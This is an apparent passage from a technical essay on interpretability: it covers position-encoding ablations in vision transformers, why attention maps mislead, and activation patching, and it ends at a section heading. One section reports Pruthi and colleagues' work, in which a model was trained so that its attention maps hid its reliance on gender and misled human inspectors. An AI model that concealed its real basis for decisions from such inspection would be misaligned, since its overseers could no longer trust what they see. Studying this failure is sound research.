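Most of the leading heads restore mainly one coordinate. When Mannes and colleagues removed a single axis from the early blocks, head 6 in NAVER-B accounted for 5.2 points of the recovery in the row probe and 0.1 in the column probe. But head 2 in NAVER-S, the most important head of all for classification, made no difference to either probe beyond the measurement noise, so the probes did not detect whatever made it important.

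These tests also use "head" more broadly than usual. Head 6 means the head numbered 6 in each of blocks 6 to 11, so it covers six heads that have separate weights and share only their number. The results cannot show whether one of them accounts for most of the effect.

### What the attention statistics showed

To see what the rebuilding heads do, Mannes and colleagues compared their attention patterns with those of "carriers", the heads whose rotations contribute most to SSDC at block 4 in the unmodified network. For the top two heads of each kind, excluding any in both lists, they averaged three statistics over blocks 6 to 11 on 64 images: the mean distance to the patches a head attends to, the entropy of its attention weights, and its attention to the extra tokens.

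One might expect a head that restores lost position to look further across the image. These heads did the opposite. The table shows the rebuilders' average minus the carriers':

| Statistic | NAVER-B | DINOv3 | NAVER-S | reg1-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, in patches | −0.05 | −0.87 | −0.19 | −0.64 |
| Entropy, in nats | −0.03 | −0.30 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Attention to extra tokens | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

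In all four networks, the rebuilding heads attended to nearer patches and spread their attention less, but attention to the extra tokens showed no consistent difference. In NAVER-B, the gap in distance is only 4 per cent of the largest gap between any two heads. Mannes and colleagues report the direction without a significance test because each group contains only one or two heads. They also say that these statistics do not explain what the rebuilding heads compute.

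The comparison group is part of the problem, because heads count as carriers based on their effect at block 4, which depends only on blocks 0 to 3. The statistics come from blocks 6 to 11, where the same head number refers to different weights. When Mannes and colleagues measured carrying at block 11 instead, the correlation between the two rankings in NAVER-B rose from 0.06 to 0.88, so the supposed contrast between two types of head largely disappeared there.

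The statistics also leave out direction, which separates a row from a column. A head that always attends to the patch directly above has a mean distance of 1 and an entropy of 0, and so does a head that always attends to the patch directly to the left. Neither statistic would distinguish these heads, even though one could help to restore rows and the other columns. Recording the average row and column offsets separately, with their signs, would be a better start.

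Heo and colleagues had earlier used attention distance and entropy to compare networks with rotations to networks with added vectors. The rotary networks attended further and more broadly in the middle layers, and Heo and colleagues speculated that this helped their accuracy. In the October study, a head's distance and entropy did not reveal how it restores position, so the speculation still needs to be tested with an intervention.

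### A network with both encodings

Heo and colleagues also released a network that uses both rotations and added position vectors. Mannes and colleagues removed each signal in turn and trained a probe at block 4 to identify which of the 196 positions a patch occupied.

| Condition | Exact place identified at block 4 |
|---|---|
| Intact | 85.1% |
| Rotations off | 88.6% |
| Added vectors removed | 4.1% |
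| Both removed | 0.8% |

Without the rotations, position was slightly easier to read than before. Classification accuracy nevertheless fell from 80.5 to 37.4 per cent. That is close to the 38.8 per cent of NAVER-B with no position information of any kind, so the added vectors did little to protect the classifier even though the probe could read them almost perfectly well. (The intact figure is lower than the 83.8 per cent in Hugging Face's *Changelog*, probably because this test used images that someone had already shrunk, so the drop is more meaningful than the level.)

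Some of the mismatch arises because a probe at block 4 is too early to detect the drop in SSDC. With the rotations off, SSDC stays close to its intact level through block 6, then falls to 0.23 at block 8, compared with 0.56 in the intact network.

The heads may also need position in a particular form. A head trained with rotations may be unable to work out the offset between two patches from their added position vectors. A third possibility is that unrotated queries and keys simply disrupt this network. Shuffled rotations would help test that, but Mannes and colleagues report them only for the purely rotary classifiers.

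The finding about rebuilding heads did not extend to this network either. Its top rebuilding head mattered no more to accuracy than ordinary heads did, and Mannes and colleagues did not test every head. The agreement across "all three classifiers" therefore applies only to networks that get position information solely from rotations.

### Matching the test to the encoding

An added position vector enters the network once, so a single early edit can have a lasting effect. In SAM, an image model with added vectors, Mannes and colleagues zeroed the row and column features that their sparse autoencoder had found at block 2. A probe then identified a patch's exact place 11.3 per cent of the time. At block 11 its accuracy was still 11.7 per cent, compared with 91.3 per cent in the intact network, so later blocks had not supplied the position again. In a rotary network, the same kind of early edit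 would have given a misleadingly mild result by the last block.

The autoencoder worked poorly on the rotary networks. Passing NAVER-B's vectors through it without removing any feature shifted SSDC by up to 0.214, compared with about 0.06 in two networks with added vectors. Even where the autoencoder worked, the edit was incomplete. When Mannes and colleagues restored the part of SAM's vectors that the autoencoder does not capture, the probe at block 2 recovered to 57 per cent.

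Shuffling the position signal can mislead in a similar way. Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, matched patches between two views of the same scene and measured the average error. In DINO, which uses added vectors, the error was 11.4 with the vectors intact, 8.4 when both images had the same shuffle, and 63.9 when the shuffles differed. In DINOv3, which uses rotations, either kind of shuffle raised the error from 11.7 to about 60. An added vector labels a place, so two images with the same scrambled labels can still be matched. Rotations depend on the offsets between patches within one image, and any shuffle scrambles those. If the test used only the shared shuffle, DINO would seem not to depend on its position vectors, even though different shuffles raise its error more than fivefold.

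## Why attention patterns can mislead

In the image models of Mannes and colleagues, the heads that restored lost position had attention patterns much like those of other heads. Comparing attention with a feature on and off can also mislead, because attention can change a lot without changing what the network computes, or barely change even though the network depends on the feature.

### When attention changes and the output does not

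A head passes on the weighted average of the value vectors, so the effect of a change in attention depends on the values:

change in output = Σ_j (weight_on(j) − weight_off(j)) × value(j)

In the four-key example, switching off the paragraph rotation raises the weight across the boundary from 0.12 to 0.50. To see what the head passes on, treat each value as a single number:

| Values in own paragraph | Values across the boundary | Output, feature on | Output, feature off |
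|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 3 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

If all four values are equal, the output can't change, because both sets of weights sum to 1. In the second row, the values differ but have the same average on both sides of the boundary, which also keeps the output unchanged in this example. The attention maps are identical in all three rows.

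Value vectors also differ in length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives an example in which a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes 2.0 to the sum, twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much this matters in BERT, an older language model in which tokens attend in both directions. For each token, they calculated the vector that a head would add to the residual stream if it put all its weight there. They then multiplied that vector's length by the actual weight to measure the token's contribution. Their 992 texts each consisted of two neighbouring Wikipedia paragraphs, with a separator marker after each paragraph. The heads put a lot of weight on separators, commas and full stops, but these tokens contributed little. For separators, the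 rank correlation between weight and the vector's original length was −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. So if a head in such a model puts more weight on the separator between two paragraphs, it may be adding less to the residual stream.

Drawing the map with these lengths instead of weights helps but doesn't solve the problem. If the four values in the example are the same vector of length 10, the length-weighted total across the boundary rises from 1.2 to 5.0 while the output stays the same. A better on/off comparison adds up the weighted vectors in each run and measures the length of the difference between the two sums. To isolate the direct effect, both sums should use the values from the "on" run.

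### Information that has already moved

By the middle of a network, a token's vector also contains information from other tokens. Suppose the first paragraph introduces Anna and the second begins with "She". A head in layer 2 may copy information about Anna into the vector for "She". A head in layer 6 can then get that information from "She" without attending across the paragraph boundary. If the layer 6 head attends directly to "Anna" when the paragraph index is off, its attention weight across the boundary rises, but it may receive much the same information as before.

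*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) shows that a model can use information from words that receive no attention. The researchers trained an LSTM with one attention layer to classify biographies by gender while putting almost no attention on the pronouns, which alone determined the correct label. When they then set that attention to exactly zero, the model still classified over 99 per cent of the biographies correctly, because the recurrent layer had already passed the information to neighbouring words. A model without a recurrent layer fell to about 50 per cent. Transformers have no recurrent layer, but every attention layer also passes information between words.

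A change in a head's output may also have no effect on the model's predictions because later layers don't use it. An attention map of that head can't show this, even if the map accounts for values.

### Plausible heads in a single-cell model

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) seems to offer an example of unused heads. It examines Geneformer, a transformer whose tokens are genes and whose inputs describe gene activity in individual cells. Researchers have used attention between genes in such models as a map of which gene regulates which.

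Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory pairs, then zeroed the outputs of the best-matching heads. The outcome measure was how well attention predicted which genes change activity when a laboratory silences another gene, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Heads removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| 5 best-matching | 0.704 |
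| 20 best-matching | 0.703 |
| 50 best-matching | 0.701 |
| 20 random | 0.697 |

None of the losses from removing the best-matching heads is statistically significant, but the loss from removing 20 random heads is. Kendiukhov concludes that the heads that look regulatory matter less than random ones.

I'd normally expect such a result to come from the model's predictions, but here the score itself comes from attention.

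The starting value of 0.704 equals the score Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13, while the match with known regulation is strongest in layer 15. If the score comes from layer 13, removing heads in later layers cannot affect it. That would explain why removing all 18 heads in layer 14 changed it by exactly zero. Random heads are spread over all layers, so some are in early enough layers to affect the score. But their effect is inconsistent, since removing 50 random heads lowered the score by only 0.0002.

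Kendiukhov also found that removing the best-matching heads changed Geneformer's own output 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. These heads may therefore matter to the model even if they aren't needed for this score. Kendiukhov acknowledges that the study has no decisive positive control, meaning a case with a known regulatory mechanism that the procedure correctly finds.

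In another, more convincing test, Kendiukhov found that how much a gene's activity varies between cells predicted the laboratory results with a score of 0.88. Calculating this variation requires no model. Adding attention to this and two other simple gene statistics lowered their combined score by 0.0004. Attention can match a known structure because both are related to something simpler, just as bright blocks on a paragraph map can come from distance.

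### When the feature matters and the maps look alike

A long value vector can also make a small change in attention important. Suppose a token's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.03 and its value vector is 20 times as long as the others. Only 2 per cent of the attention has moved, but the token's contribution has grown as much as another token's would if that token's weight rose by 0.40.

*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a blog post from June 2026, describes a small transformer that shows how little an attention map may reveal. The model receives a memory of bits and an address, and must output the bit stored at that address. Flipping the addressed bit changed the output correctly about 99.5 per cent of the time, while flipping any other bit changed it about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the model almost always reads the right cell.

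With a small memory, the attention maps showed how the lookup worked. One layer gathered the address, and the next attended sharply to the addressed cell. With a larger memory and a deeper model, the final token's attention barely concentrated on the correct cell for most addresses. Copying parts of the residual stream from a normal run into a run with the flipped bit did show where the bit's value travelled from layer to layer. The attractive explanations that one layer refines a lookup begun by earlier ones, and that each head handles different addresses, both failed. The post gives no figures for the attention or the copying experiment, and it covers one toy model, so this is an example of what can happen and little evidence of how often it does.

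A similar mismatch appears when a language model is told not to use a certain word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports that the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model went on to use it and 0.012 when it didn't. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over heads, so a few heads could still differ sharply between failures and successes.

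### Other cues for the same structure

A feature can also look unused because the network gets the same information elsewhere. Most texts mark a new paragraph with a line break, and the wording often changes too. If a head can find the boundary from either the paragraph index or the line break, switching off the index alone may not change its attention.

The way to find out is to vary both cues. The experimenter replaces each line break with a neutral token, which keeps all distances the same, and runs the on/off comparison on both versions of the text. With invented numbers, the weight across the boundary might look like this:

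| | Line breaks present | Line breaks replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph index on | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Paragraph index off | 0.14 | 0.50 |

The second column shows that the head can use the index when the line breaks are gone. Someone who looked only at the first column would conclude that the head does not use the index. Changes in wording are harder to remove than line breaks, but the experimenter can compare paragraphs that continue a topic with paragraphs that start a new one.

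Language models can also learn a great deal about position from the causal mask. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary and masked language models from scratch, with different kinds of position signal and with none. Masked language models fill in missing words and can attend in both directions. The figures are perplexities (lower is better), and the two columns come from different tasks.

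| Position signal | Ordinary model, 1.3 billion parameters | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned vectors | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sine and cosine vectors | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| Score penalty that grows with distance | 12.51 | 4.00 |

The ordinary model does almost as well without a position signal as with learned vectors, though the distance penalty helps it more clearly. The masked model fails without a position signal. Within four layers, probes could recover position from the ordinary model without a signal, and by the middle layer they did so about as well as in the model with learned vectors. Haviv and colleagues also shuffled the words before a randomly chosen token. The loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model was using word order as well as storing it.

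They conjecture that the model computes how many tokens come before each one. A simple way to do this is for a head to attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones. Token i then gives the first token a weight of 1/i. If the first token has a distinctive value, the size of its contribution reveals i.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a different signal. Token 10 averages over the first ten values and token 11 over the same ten plus one more, so their outputs are similar. With equal weights and values that are unrelated and equally long, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions m and n, where m is the earlier one, is

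similarity(m, n) = √(m / n)

Token 10 therefore has a similarity of 0.95 with token 11, 0.71 with token 20 and 0.50 with token 40. The same averaging makes later outputs shorter, in proportion to 1/√n. Chi and colleagues (2023) based an earlier account on this effect.

Zuo and colleagues tested both accounts in small models trained to add, reverse, index or reorder short strings. They measured how often the nearer of two tokens had the more similar vector, which would happen about half the time by chance. In untrained models, the share was at least 97 per cent after one layer. In trained models, it was 80 to 95 per cent after the first layer and stayed above 75 per cent in later ones. Vector length followed position much less reliably after training. The inputs had at most about 22 characters, so it's unclear how well the similarity signal would work over a thousand tokens.

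The mask alone gives the order of tokens but not the paragraph breaks. A head could still work out the paragraph number without a built-in index. If it attended equally to the first token and to every line break so far, the first token's weight would be 1 in paragraph one, 1/2 in paragraph two and 1/3 in paragraph three.

Such replacements are a bigger problem for retrained ablations than for in-place ones. The models that Haviv and colleagues trained could learn to use the mask throughout training. A network that loses its position signal after training can use only cues that its existing weights already respond to. In the rotary image models, these cues include rotations left on in later layers.

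### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about many of these problems in 2019 and 2020, mostly using recurrent networks. In the typical model, an LSTM read a text, a single attention layer averaged the resulting word vectors, and a classifier used the average to make a prediction. Researchers disagreed about whether the words with the most attention explained that prediction.

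Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared attention with the effect of deleting each word and with gradients, which measure how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 with an LSTM, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to about 0.65 when the model encoded each word separately instead. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlation was lower with the LSTM because it mixes information between words before attention is applied. They also cautioned that neither gradients nor word deletion gives the ground truth.

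Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found this part of the argument convincing in *Attention is not not Explanation*. It probably applies to the later layers of transformers, which also mix tokens heavily, though the correlations there may differ in size.

They disagreed with Jain and Wallace's other premise, that different attention should produce a different prediction. Jain and Wallace had kept the trained network fixed and replaced its attention weights by hand. Shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction. Jain and Wallace could also often find weights that were almost as different as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. A diabetes classifier was a partial exception, because changing the attention did change the prediction when the classifier had predicted that a patient had the disease.

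Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that the network would never have produced those weights, because the attention layer had learned its weights together with the rest of the network. The search also had far more weights to adjust than outputs to match, since an average film review has 179 tokens, and so 179 weights, but the prediction is a single number. Even if other weights lead to the same prediction, the original ones may still correctly describe how this network reached it.

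"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes several tests, including one that trains models with attention fixed to be equal for all words. On a news classification task, these models had an F1 score (1 is perfect) of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. The paper argues that changing the weights by hand proves little on a task where learned attention barely helps. On a diabetes task, fixing attention lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706, so learned attention did contribute there. Training the same model from eight random seeds also showed that attention varied a lot on some tasks, even though nobody had altered the weights.

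In the most demanding test, they trained an entire second network to make the same predictions with different attention. It did so, but its attention could not differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search without affecting the predictions. They then gave both sets of weights to a simple classifier that processes each word separately. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered, although on one of the four tasks the alternative weights did just as well. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later reported that the same kind of training could not produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks.

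Differences in a transformer's attention should be compared with the ordinary variation between seeds. Attention weights set by hand are also a poor guide to what the network does. Comparing runs with the feature on and off largely avoids this problem because the network computes its own weights in both, although turning the feature off may put the network in an unfamiliar state.

Pruthi and colleagues challenged another assumption, that a word with almost no attention has almost no influence. They trained several models, including BERT, with a penalty for attention to chosen words. In one task, BERT had to judge whether a film review was positive when the input also contained an unrelated sentence. They blocked attention between the review and the sentence in every layer, so only the marker used for classification could attend to both. The penalty reduced the marker's attention to the review,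 measured in the head where it was highest, from 96.2 per cent to below 0.01 per cent. Accuracy fell only from 90.8 to 90.7 per cent, compared with 50.4 per cent without the review.

The paper does not explain how BERT kept using words that it was penalised for attending to. In a simpler model, the vectors of the penalised words grew longer, which made up for their tiny attention weights. In other models, the workaround changed with the random seed. Three people who looked at the manipulated attention maps of an occupation classifier thought that gender influenced none of its predictions, although the model relied on it.

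This part of the dispute applies most directly to transformers. It shows what is possible when training includes a penalty designed to hide information. Ordinary training has no such penalty, but some position features do reduce attention. For example, LaneRoPE's bias reduces attention between sequences, so low attention between them after fine-tuning would not prove that little information passes.

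### Equal attention can solve a bracket puzzle

Results on an artificial language show that a transformer may not need a recognisable attention pattern. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied strings of matched brackets, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The correct closing bracket depends on the last unmatched opening bracket, so one would expect a head to attend to that opening bracket.

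Wen and colleagues proved that this is unnecessary. They considered two-layer transformers whose first layer reports only each bracket's type and nesting depth. For perfect predictions at any length, the second layer must satisfy a balance condition: the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket have to cancel. With weights w and values v, leaving aside a normalisation step,

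w(open) v(open) + w(close) v(close) = 0

A transformer can match brackets with equal attention if the opening and closing brackets in a pair have opposite values. After "[()", the two round brackets cancel, leaving only the square bracket to be closed. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with equal attention everywhere and no position encoding can generate the bracket language at any length, though it needs the causal mask and a starting token. When they trained models with attention fixed this way, accuracy was above 99 per cent.

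In another experiment, models learned their own attention, using 40 random seeds. The average squared difference between two models' attention tables on the same string was 2.20 with a position encoding and 2.27 without. Completely random attention tables would give 2.85. All the models predicted the final bracket correctly at least 97 per cent of the time on strings like those in training.

This is another reason to use in-place ablation. Two of these models, one trained with position encoding and one without, would probably have very different attention maps, but so would two models both trained with it.

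The models had trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets and did much worse on strings of 400 to 500, so they had not all learned the same perfect rule. Performance on the long strings was better when matched pairs came closer to cancelling. Cancelling depends on values as well as attention, so it is not visible on an attention map. Attention is not always this arbitrary, since the variation between seeds dropped to 0.24 when Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer to output only type and depth. They stress that their results do not rule out interpretable patterns, or methods that study the network as a whole.

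### What switching the feature off adds

Attention maps alone can't distinguish the effect of the paragraph index from the effects of the distance, wording and line breaks that usually change with it. An on/off comparison can, because it changes only the index. If the code is correct, any difference in attention larger than rounding error comes from that change.

Comparing attention with the feature on and off tests a causal claim about attention, which is more modest than using attention to explain a prediction. In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) draw on the philosophy of science to argue that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations. Whether or not they are right, the on/off comparison treats attention as the effect and the paragraph number as the supposed cause. An experimenter can change that number without changing the text.

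In the four-key example, the comparison shows that the rotation keeps the head's attention across the boundary low. It doesn't show what the head does with the information it reads, whether any later layer uses the head's output, or whether that output changes, since that depends on the values. It also doesn't show that the true paragraph breaks matter, because even random labels changed attention in Xiang's networks.

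If attention doesn't change, we can conclude only that this head's pattern did not depend on the feature for these texts when all their other cues were present.

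## Testing whether the change in attention matters to the output

When attention does change, the experimenter can test whether the output depends on it by storing the attention patterns from the "on" run and inserting them into the "off" run. The chosen heads then read from the same tokens as when the feature was on, while the network computes everything else, including the values, with the feature off. If the output moves back towards that of the "on" run, the change in those patterns matters. Researchers call this kind of copying between runs activation patching. With loss as the outcome,

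share recovered = (loss_off − loss_copied) / (loss_off − loss_on)

The experimenter can also insert attention patterns from the "off" run into the "on" run and measure how much worse the output gets. The results often differ from those of inserting "on" patterns into the "off" run.

### Copying patterns in a graph puzzle

In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) copied attention patterns from one run to another in small transformers that follow arrows in a graph. In one test, the first run starts at node C, where an arrow leads to D, and answers D. The second run uses a different graph, in which A leads to B and C leads to E. It starts at A and answers B. If a head's pattern determines which arrow the network looks up, inserting the first run's pattern into the second should make the network look up C in the second graph and answer E, which neither run gave before.

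When Wu and colleagues copied only the attention pattern of one selected head, the model answered E in 77.8 per cent of cases. When they copied the head's whole output, which includes the values, it answered D in 80.9 per cent. A result this specific is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because damage alone would not make the model favour E.

They also ran something close to an on/off comparison. They trained a small linear map that changes the network's internal vectors so that the network moves one step further along the graph, and ran the same inputs with and without the map. Accuracy on the extra step was 99.7 per cent with the map and 39.2 per cent without it. Copying the attention patterns from the run with the map into the run without it raised accuracy to 61.6 per cent, which recovers 37 per cent of the difference. Copying them the other way lowered accuracy from 99.7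 to 68.1 per cent, which removes 52 per cent of the difference.

In Ouro, a language model with 2.6 billion parameters, copying the attention patterns of 16 selected heads gave 248 correct answers out of 256, compared with 251 for the run with the map. Copying only the values gave no correct answers, and neither did copying patterns from an unrelated graph or from comparison heads. The map changes the values as well as the attention weights, so copying the patterns alone was not guaranteed to recover the correct answers.

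### Why copying every pattern proves nothing with RoPE

With RoPE, copying the patterns of all heads in all layers always recovers 100 per cent of the difference. Both runs begin with the same token vectors, and the rotation does not touch the values, so the first layer has the same values in both runs. A head that receives its "on" weights therefore computes

Σ_j weight_on(j) × value(j)

which is exactly its output in the "on" run. The second layer then gets the same input as in the "on" run, so its values match too, and the argument repeats up to the final output.

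This holds whether the network uses the paragraph index as intended or has only adapted to meaningless labels. It also holds for any other feature that acts only on attention scores, such as LaneRoPE's bias. The full copy is still worth running once to check the code, because any shortfall larger than rounding error means there is a bug.

When position vectors are added to token vectors, copying the attention patterns from the "on" run into the "off" run may not fully restore the output. If x is a token's vector, p its position vector and V the matrix that produces values, the value is V(x + p) = Vx + Vp. Deleting p in the "off" run removes Vp from every value, and also removes p from the residual stream, which the feed-forward blocks take as input. Copying all the attention patterns restores neither, so the share of the output difference it recovers measures how much of the feature's effect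 depends on the attention weights.

*When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) separates the effect of the attention weights from that of the values by replacing only the weights, only the values, or both. It expresses each effect as a share of the effect of replacing both. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a related method that freezes the attention weights while changing something earlier in the network. Any remaining effect must have passed through the values or around the attention layer.

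Some rotary models also fall outside the guarantee. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, rotate each value along with its key, then rotate the head's output back according to the query's position. A token's contribution then depends on its distance from the query, even if its attention weight stays the same. They note that the language model DeepSeek-V4 uses the same operation for a different reason. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that a single compressed entry serves as both key and value, so position information in the key also enters the value. If a paragraph index rotated the values in this way, copying every attention weight might not recover the whole difference.

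### Copying only the heads in the prediction

In an ordinary RoPE model, the informative test copies only the heads or token pairs that the experimenter named in advance. Take an invented example in which the named heads are 4 of 64:

| Run | Loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Feature on | 2.00 | |
| Feature off | 2.40 | |
| Off, with "on" patterns in the 4 named heads | 2.10 | 75% |
| Off, with "on" patterns in 4 random heads | 2.36 | 10% |

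The named heads recover 0.30 of the 0.40 lost, and the random heads recover 0.04. The 0.04 should be an average over many random sets, with the spread reported, because a single set might include an important head. Each random set should also have the same number of heads from each layer as the named set. A stricter comparison draws the random heads only from those whose patterns changed about as much as the named heads' patterns did, since copying a pattern that hardly changed can't affect the output much.

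If the experimenter chooses the heads by trying them all, the final test needs texts that weren't used to choose them. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tried each of 1,152 heads on one set of image pairs, then tested the chosen heads once on a separate set.

The source of the copied patterns needs a control too. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a control that copies head outputs from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and requires the matched prompt to do better than both this control and random heads. For a paragraph index, a natural control copies patterns from a run on the same text with evenly spaced paragraph numbers. If those patterns also recover 75 per cent, the named heads matter to the output, but there is no evidence that the real paragraph breaks do.

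Copying attention weights for only some token pairs can leave a head with weights that don't sum to 1. In the four-key example, if the experimenter copies only the "on" weights for the two keys across the boundary and leaves the other two at their "off" values, the weights are 0.25, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.06. They sum to 0.62, so the head's output shrinks for a reason unrelated to paragraphs. Copying the scores and then applying softmax avoids this. The scores become 4, 4, 2 and 2, and the weights are the same as in the "on" run. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* uses this method for image tokens, replacing a head's scores for them while keeping its values and its scores for text tokens unchanged.

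An attention pattern copied from the "on" run also reflects the feature's effects on earlier layers. To test only the head's own use of the coordinate, the experimenter can turn that head's rotation back on in the "off" run and let it compute a new pattern. If copying the pattern recovers much more than this does, the head's pattern depends on information that other heads supply.

Average loss can hide changes that cancel, such as better predictions after paragraph breaks and worse ones elsewhere. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) measures recovery over the logits, the network's raw scores for all possible next tokens. For a paragraph feature, it also makes sense to report the loss separately for tokens just after a break.

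### Why the shares need not add up

If the four named heads recover 75 per cent, the other 60 do not necessarily account for the remaining 25. Suppose the experimenter inserts the named heads' "off" patterns into the "on" run and the loss rises only from 2.00 to 2.12. That increase of 0.12 is much smaller than the 0.30 recovered by inserting the same heads' "on" patterns into the "off" run. A likely reason is that other heads supply much of the same information when the feature is on, so removing the named heads' contribution does little harm.

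Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the difference between the two directions an interaction, here 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. They measured it in GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary", and used sentences in which no name repeats for comparison. The outcome was the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Copying one important head's output from the normal run into the comparison run raised this logit difference by 2.58, while copying in the opposite direction lowered it by only 0.29. Testing only the second direction would have made this head look fairly unimportant.

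Replacing the outputs of more heads can have a smaller effect. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads that earlier research had identified as responsible for the task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the 26 are working normally, but shift it towards the wrong name by 1.08 when the outputs of the 26 are replaced.

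Restoring one head at a time can miss effects that depend on several heads. If one head marks which paragraph a token belongs to and a later head uses that mark, restoring either one alone may recover nothing. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) disabled 54 sets of attention heads and then restored them. The median number of correct answers out of 15 was 4 with the heads disabled, 5.5 with the best single head restored and 8 with all of them restored, compared with 8.5 in the intact models.

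Part of the problem is that later heads recompute their outputs after an earlier head's output is replaced with a copy from another run. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) studied two heads in the name task, one of which feeds the other. When both heads' outputs were set to chosen values, their effects were nearly additive. The effects of two ordinary copies need not be, because changing only the earlier head can also change the later one's output.

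Vaidvanathan and colleagues also proved that the interaction is small when the two runs are internally similar. Both directions ranked heads almost identically when the two inputs differed by one word (rank correlation 0.996), but the correlation fell to 0.15 for the name task in a larger GPT-2 model. Recovery shares should therefore be easier to interpret after merging two paragraphs than after removing the index from a whole document.

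### Compensation by later components

The loss in the "off" run may understate what the feature contributed, because later components can offset part of the damage. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the damage from the response on the same name task. They removed heads that retrieve the right name and divided the result as follows:

loss at the output = contribution removed − weaker suppression − other components' response − normalisation

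The second term on the right comes from heads that normally lower the logit of the name the network is about to predict. When the retrieval heads stop raising the logit of "Mary", these heads lower it less. The third term is the net change in all other attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and the last comes from the rescaling before the final output.

Gupta and colleagues compared models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 to the logit difference. In a model with 410 million parameters, the responses added about 0.55, leaving the logit difference slightly higher than before the removal. In a model with 12 billion parameters, about 0.38 of the 0.5 was not recovered. Much of the gap arises because the smaller model has more suppression to lose. Suppression lowers the logit difference by 1.1 in the intact smaller model and by only 0.2 in the intact larger one.

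This agrees with Ahmad and colleagues' view that removing a signal releases opposition that was already there. It also complicates comparing networks of different sizes, because a small network whose loss barely rises without its paragraph index may have relied on the index as much as a large one whose loss rises a lot. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend in a second family of models, but only for this task, so it may not hold for position features.

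A component's change from harming the output to helping it is only weak evidence that a backup has switched on. One head in the study by Vaidvanathan and colleagues went from −0.36 to +0.24 after they disrupted the main name-retrieving heads. But the sign can also change gradually. Ahmad and colleagues found neurons whose opposition weakened steadily as the signal shrank, reached zero and then turned into support.

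In the invented example, inserting the "on" patterns of the named heads also changes how later components respond, so 75 per cent is the net effect of both. To estimate the heads' contribution alone, the experimenter can hold the outputs of later components at their "off" values while inserting the patterns. Gupta and colleagues used a similar control, holding selected heads at their normal output after the damage and letting the rest of the network run.

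### Tasks that only structure can solve

Even if the named heads recover most of the loss, the network might use the paragraph index for something other than keeping paragraphs apart. Xiang's networks had a higher loss under false paragraph numbers, but general disruption could also have caused that. A behavioural test needs a false paragraph number that predicts a particular wrong answer.

Take the sentences "Anna has a dog. The door is red. Ben has a cat." and ask whose paragraph mentions the door. If the paragraph break comes after the second sentence, the answer is Anna, and if it comes before, the answer is Ben. The text contains no line breaks, so the words are identical and only the structural coordinates differ. These invented results show how two networks might respond:

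| Position of the break | Network A answers "Ben" | Network B answers "Ben" |
|---|---|---|
| After "The door is red" | 6% | 6% |
| Before "The door is red" | 92% | 51% |
| No break (constant index) | 48% | 50% |

Network A's answers follow the coordinate. Network B gets the first version right but answers at random when the break moves, as a damaged network would. If the experimenter scored only accuracy against the original answer, both networks would seem to depend on the index.

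The names need to swap places in half the examples so that a preference for the first name can't produce the result. In a design like Xiang's, moving the paragraph and sentence indices together tests the whole paragraph encoding, and separating their effects requires another version of the test. The network must also be capable of the task. Xiang's small networks probably aren't, so their failure would be weak evidence about how they use paragraphs.

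### Position increments that follow word boundaries

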